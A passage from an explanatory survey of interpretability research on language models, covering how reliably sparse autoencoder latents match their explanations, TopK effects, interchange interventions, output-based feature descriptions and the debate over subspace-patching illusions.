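The researchers first applied the test to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 latents and kept the 2,061 that were active often enough and stayed active on their own examples after these were shortened. Most of these latents had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 with an explanation score of at least 0.9, 82 (6 per cent) were active on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth. Sensitivity correlated only weakly with explanation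 scores (0.24), so neither measure can replace the other.

These results would mean little if GPT-4.1 mini had written texts that did not match the examples. To check this, annotators compared 102 texts with a latent's activating examples without knowing where each text came from. Among the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent, they judged 79 per cent indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of real activating texts. The second figure is based on only 24 texts, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 64 and 93 per cent. The annotators rated all the texts written for other latents as weakly related or unrelated. Poorly matched texts therefore do not explain most of the failures.

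The check shows that the texts look alike to people, but they may still lack the property that activates the latent. A latent with low sensitivity might respond reliably to a narrower property that nobody noticed. But its apparent meaning would then be wrong, and a researcher who used it to find every harmful request, for instance, would still miss many.

Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One likely cause is that larger SAEs have more specialised latents, which can activate in place of a general one, as happened with the latent for words beginning with "s". The filters removed about half of the latents from the smaller SAEs and 79 per cent from the largest, so these averages do not cover rare latents or those that depend on a long context.

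### A fixed budget of active latents

A TopK SAE computes a score for every latent and keeps only the k highest, setting the rest to zero. A latent can therefore become inactive because another latent overtakes it, even if its own score hardly changes. Suppose k is 3 and the four highest scores are 5.0, 3.2, 1.42 and 1.40. If rewording the text lowers the third score to 1.39 and leaves the others unchanged, that latent drops to fourth place and its activation falls from 1.42 to zero.

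Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They trained SAEs with three sizes and three values of k on GPT-2, and checked whether latents that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. For latents active on between 0.5 and 5 per cent of inputs, which they call rare, the averages were:

| | Lowest setting | Middle | Highest |
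|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity by k (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Sensitivity by number of latents (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

A larger k lowered sensitivity but improved reconstruction, so choosing k by reconstruction error alone would produce the least sensitive latents. The number of latents made little difference to sensitivity. The latents closest to the cutoff became inactive on 94.1 per cent of paraphrases, compared with 0.6 per cent for those furthest above it. One latent that had just made the cutoff at rank 128 fell to rank 155 after a paraphrase.

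These results seem to contradict those for Gemma, where sensitivity fell with the number of latents and rose slightly when more latents could be active, but the experiments differed in several ways. The Gemma SAEs used a separate threshold for each latent instead of a shared limit on how many could be active. They were also much larger, and most of their latents activated too rarely for Huang and colleagues to count. The GPT-2 test averaged the activations of all the tokens in a text before passing the result to the SAE, although the SAE was trained on single tokens. This average may activate latents that no single token in the text would.

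A larger k also adds weakly active latents to the average. An SAE with k = 128 can have up to 96 more active latents than one with k = 32, and these extra latents are the most easily displaced from the top k. The strongest latents might be just as stable in both SAEs. A paraphrase can also remove what a latent detects, such as the word "because", in which case the latent should become inactive.

Huang and colleagues also added a term to the training objective that penalises latents that lose their place when a text is paraphrased. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555 with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. It helped only slightly in a Qwen model (1.7 percentage points) and not at all in a Gemma model, so it may not be a general solution.

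### Interchange interventions

A unit can reliably indicate something about the input without the network using it. An interchange intervention tests use by giving a unit the activation it has on a different input. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* uses the prompt "The year after Y is", which GPT-2 XL completes correctly:

1. Run the network on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
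2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. Read the answer. If the neuron carries the year that the network uses, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

The score is the share of input pairs for which the answer changes as predicted. The network must already be able to do the task, or it might give a wrong answer simply because it can't produce the right one.

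The researchers also used tasks about unit conversion, comparing numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. For each concept, they replaced the activations of a growing share of the neurons in a layer, starting with those whose GPT-4 explanations matched the concept with the highest scores. Choosing neurons this way worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for numbers, where it did somewhat better. Choosing the neurons whose activity best tracked the concept in the test inputs worked far better. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons by this measure accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. So the network did use information in these neurons, but GPT-4's explanations were not a reliable way to find them.

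The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer in the predicted way. This is weaker evidence against individual neurons than it may seem, because the score counts only complete changes of answer. Suppose 500 neurons contribute equally to the year, and the answer changes once half of them have new values. Changing one neuron then has only 1/250 of the effect needed to change the answer, so its score is zero even though the network uses it. Measuring how the probabilities of the two answers change would detect smaller contributions.

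### Explanations based on output

An explanation written from activating examples describes what activates a unit, but may not describe how the unit affects the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) instead bases explanations on the output, using one of two methods. Vocabulary projection multiplies the unit's direction by the matrix the network uses to score possible next tokens, which shows which tokens the direction gives the highest scores. Token change sets the unit to a high value on 32 random passages and records which tokens' scores change most. A language model then turns the list of tokens from either method into an explanation.

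The researchers tested each unit's explanation on inputs and outputs. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fitted the explanation and five that did not, and the explanation passed if the unit was more active on the first five. This test is easy to pass, since the explanation "animals" would usually pass even if the unit responded only to pets. For the output test, the network continued short prompts such as "I think" while the researchers amplified the unit, and then while they amplified each of two random units. A language model read the three sets of texts and chose the one that matched the explanation, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

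Explanations written from activating examples generally did better on the input test, while those based on output usually did better on the output test. For one group of Gemma 2 latents, the example-based explanations passed the output test 49.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for vocabulary projection and 54.9 per cent for token change, which are both output-based methods. Explanations that combined both kinds of evidence did best overall. For example, one latent was mainly active on text about business competition and made words about war more likely. Neither fact explains the latent alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

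Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input-based and output-based explanations for 100 latents whose explanations passed both tests. The two explanations were similar for 41 per cent of the latents and had no clear relation for 13 per cent. For the other 46 per cent, the output-based explanation was either more general or described a different aspect of the latent.

Liu and colleagues found even less overlap. Of 215 latents with reliable explanations of both input and output, only 29.3 per cent had the same meaning for both. Another 63.7 per cent had different but related meanings, and the researchers could not establish a connection for the other 7 per cent. One latent was active on "progress" and made British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry" more likely. The distinction between the same meaning and a related one is partly a matter of judgment. The researchers counted a latent that was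 active on tourism and made destinations such as Malibu more likely as having two meanings, but one that was active on building materials and made "mortar" more likely as having one.

Output-based explanations can also help find inputs that activate a latent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents that had never been active in a public dataset and built prompts from the tokens each latent promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62 per cent of the latents in SAEs trained on the residual stream, the running vector to which each part of a language model adds its output, but only 9 per cent in SAEs trained on the output of MLP layers, which contain the network's neurons. A latent that seems dead may therefore activate only on rare inputs. However, most of the successful prompts consisted of only a start-of-text marker and one token, and such unusual inputs are weak evidence of what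 the latent does in ordinary text.

Amplifying a latent shows its effect at the amplified strength, which may be well above its usual level. This effect is good evidence for someone who wants to steer the network, but weaker evidence that the network normally relies on the latent.

### When patching a direction misleads

Because a feature may be a direction across many neurons, researchers also apply interchange interventions to directions. This is called subspace patching. If v is a direction of length 1, and h and h′ are a layer's activations on the original input and the other input, the patched activation is

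h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

Only the part of the activation along v changes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that changing only that part can change the output as predicted even if the network does not normally use the direction. They illustrate this with a network that turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output always equals x. Only the third value carries x to the output, because the first, which also equals x, has no connection to the output, and the second is connected but always zero.

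Now take v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two values. With an original input of 1 and another input of 5, patching along v gives

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if v carried the input. The patch took the difference between the two inputs from the first value and moved it into the second, where it affected the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

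They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave the book to", where the right answer is "Mary". The network uses the order of the two names to choose the right one. They used optimisation to search for a direction that would make the network prefer the wrong name when they patched it from a sentence with the names in the other order. They did this in the residual stream and in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. At least three quarters of the dimensions of the MLP layer's hidden activations have no effect on its output, so they repeated the patch without the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions. For the residual stream, they removed the part that has no effect on the components known to read the name order.

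| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: the whole layer | −8% | 0% |
| MLP: the direction found | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: the same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream: the whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: the direction found | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: the same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

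A reduction above 100 per cent means the network preferred the wrong name on average. In the residual stream, patching the direction worked with or without the disconnected part, and patching the whole vector also worked. In the MLP layer, most of the effect came from a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. The researchers even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random ones.

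Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used. They say that natural activity often varies along directions that later parts of a network ignore, so the effects are facts about the network's geometry. They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. In the three-value network, the direction (0, 0, 1) carries the signal, and removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20 per cent of the original effect.

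That figure depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length 1. The patching formula requires rescaling it to length 1, which returns the output to 5, so the direction passes the test. But (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, and without rescaling it keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than the good direction does. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test fails in this network, though with rescaling it fails because both directions pass. The network is a special case because it has a single output and only one direction in the hidden values can affect it. In GPT-2, the test did separate the two directions.

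Wu and colleagues also interpret the 4.2 per cent of changed answers as a failure to find anything in the MLP layer. They note that a reduction in preference can look large when nothing important has changed. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50 per cent. But GPT-2's preference was much stronger, with average odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name. A 46.7 per cent reduction in preference lowers those odds to roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect for one direction in one layer.

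Their objection to another experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction using one pair of facts and then tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only produce one particular answer, so it is weak evidence of how the network stores facts. The experiment with names avoids this problem because its test sentences used new names, objects and templates.

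Both sides accept that directions of this kind are probably common and mainly disagree about what finding one shows. A successful patch shows that a direction can control the output. To claim that the network normally uses the direction, a researcher also needs evidence that the relevant information passes through that part of the network. Patching the whole layer is a simple check, and here the result was evidence that the network doesn't normally use the MLP direction.

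### Coherent features with no measured effect

A latent with a clear meaning can appear to do nothing when a researcher changes it, possibly because the experiment measured the wrong effect. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the weights of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 to identify latents that favour a coherent group of output tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "refrigeration". They set each latent to zero on a text that activated it and measured the change in the score of the token it favoured most. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for otherwise similar latents that did not favour a coherent group.

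About a quarter of the latents in the Gemma models favoured such a group, though this share depends on the chosen thresholds. Other latents affected which earlier tokens the next layer attended to. Setting these latents to zero changed the relevant attention far more than zeroing comparison latents did. A researcher who looked only for related words in the output could easily miss this effect. Liu and Deng did not test whether the changes in attention altered the network's answers, so their results show only that the latents affect the next step of the computation.

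Redundancy can also hide a unit's effect. Removing one unit may change very little if others carry the same information, and some networks have backup components that become active when another component stops working. Changing the units together would then have a larger effect than the results from changing each one alone suggest. The effect also depends on the task, since a latent that represents years may be important for dates but irrelevant to a question about capital cities.

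Finally, the network may not use the feature. An SAE trained on the hidden activations of an MLP layer has to reconstruct all the variation in them, including variation that cannot affect the layer's output. A latent could track recipes perfectly along a direction that has no effect on the output, and changing it would then do nothing. One failed intervention is not enough to distinguish this case from redundancy or a badly chosen task. The claim that a latent is unused is more credible if changing it in many of the texts that activate it does not affect later layers or the output, while the same changes to comparison latents do.
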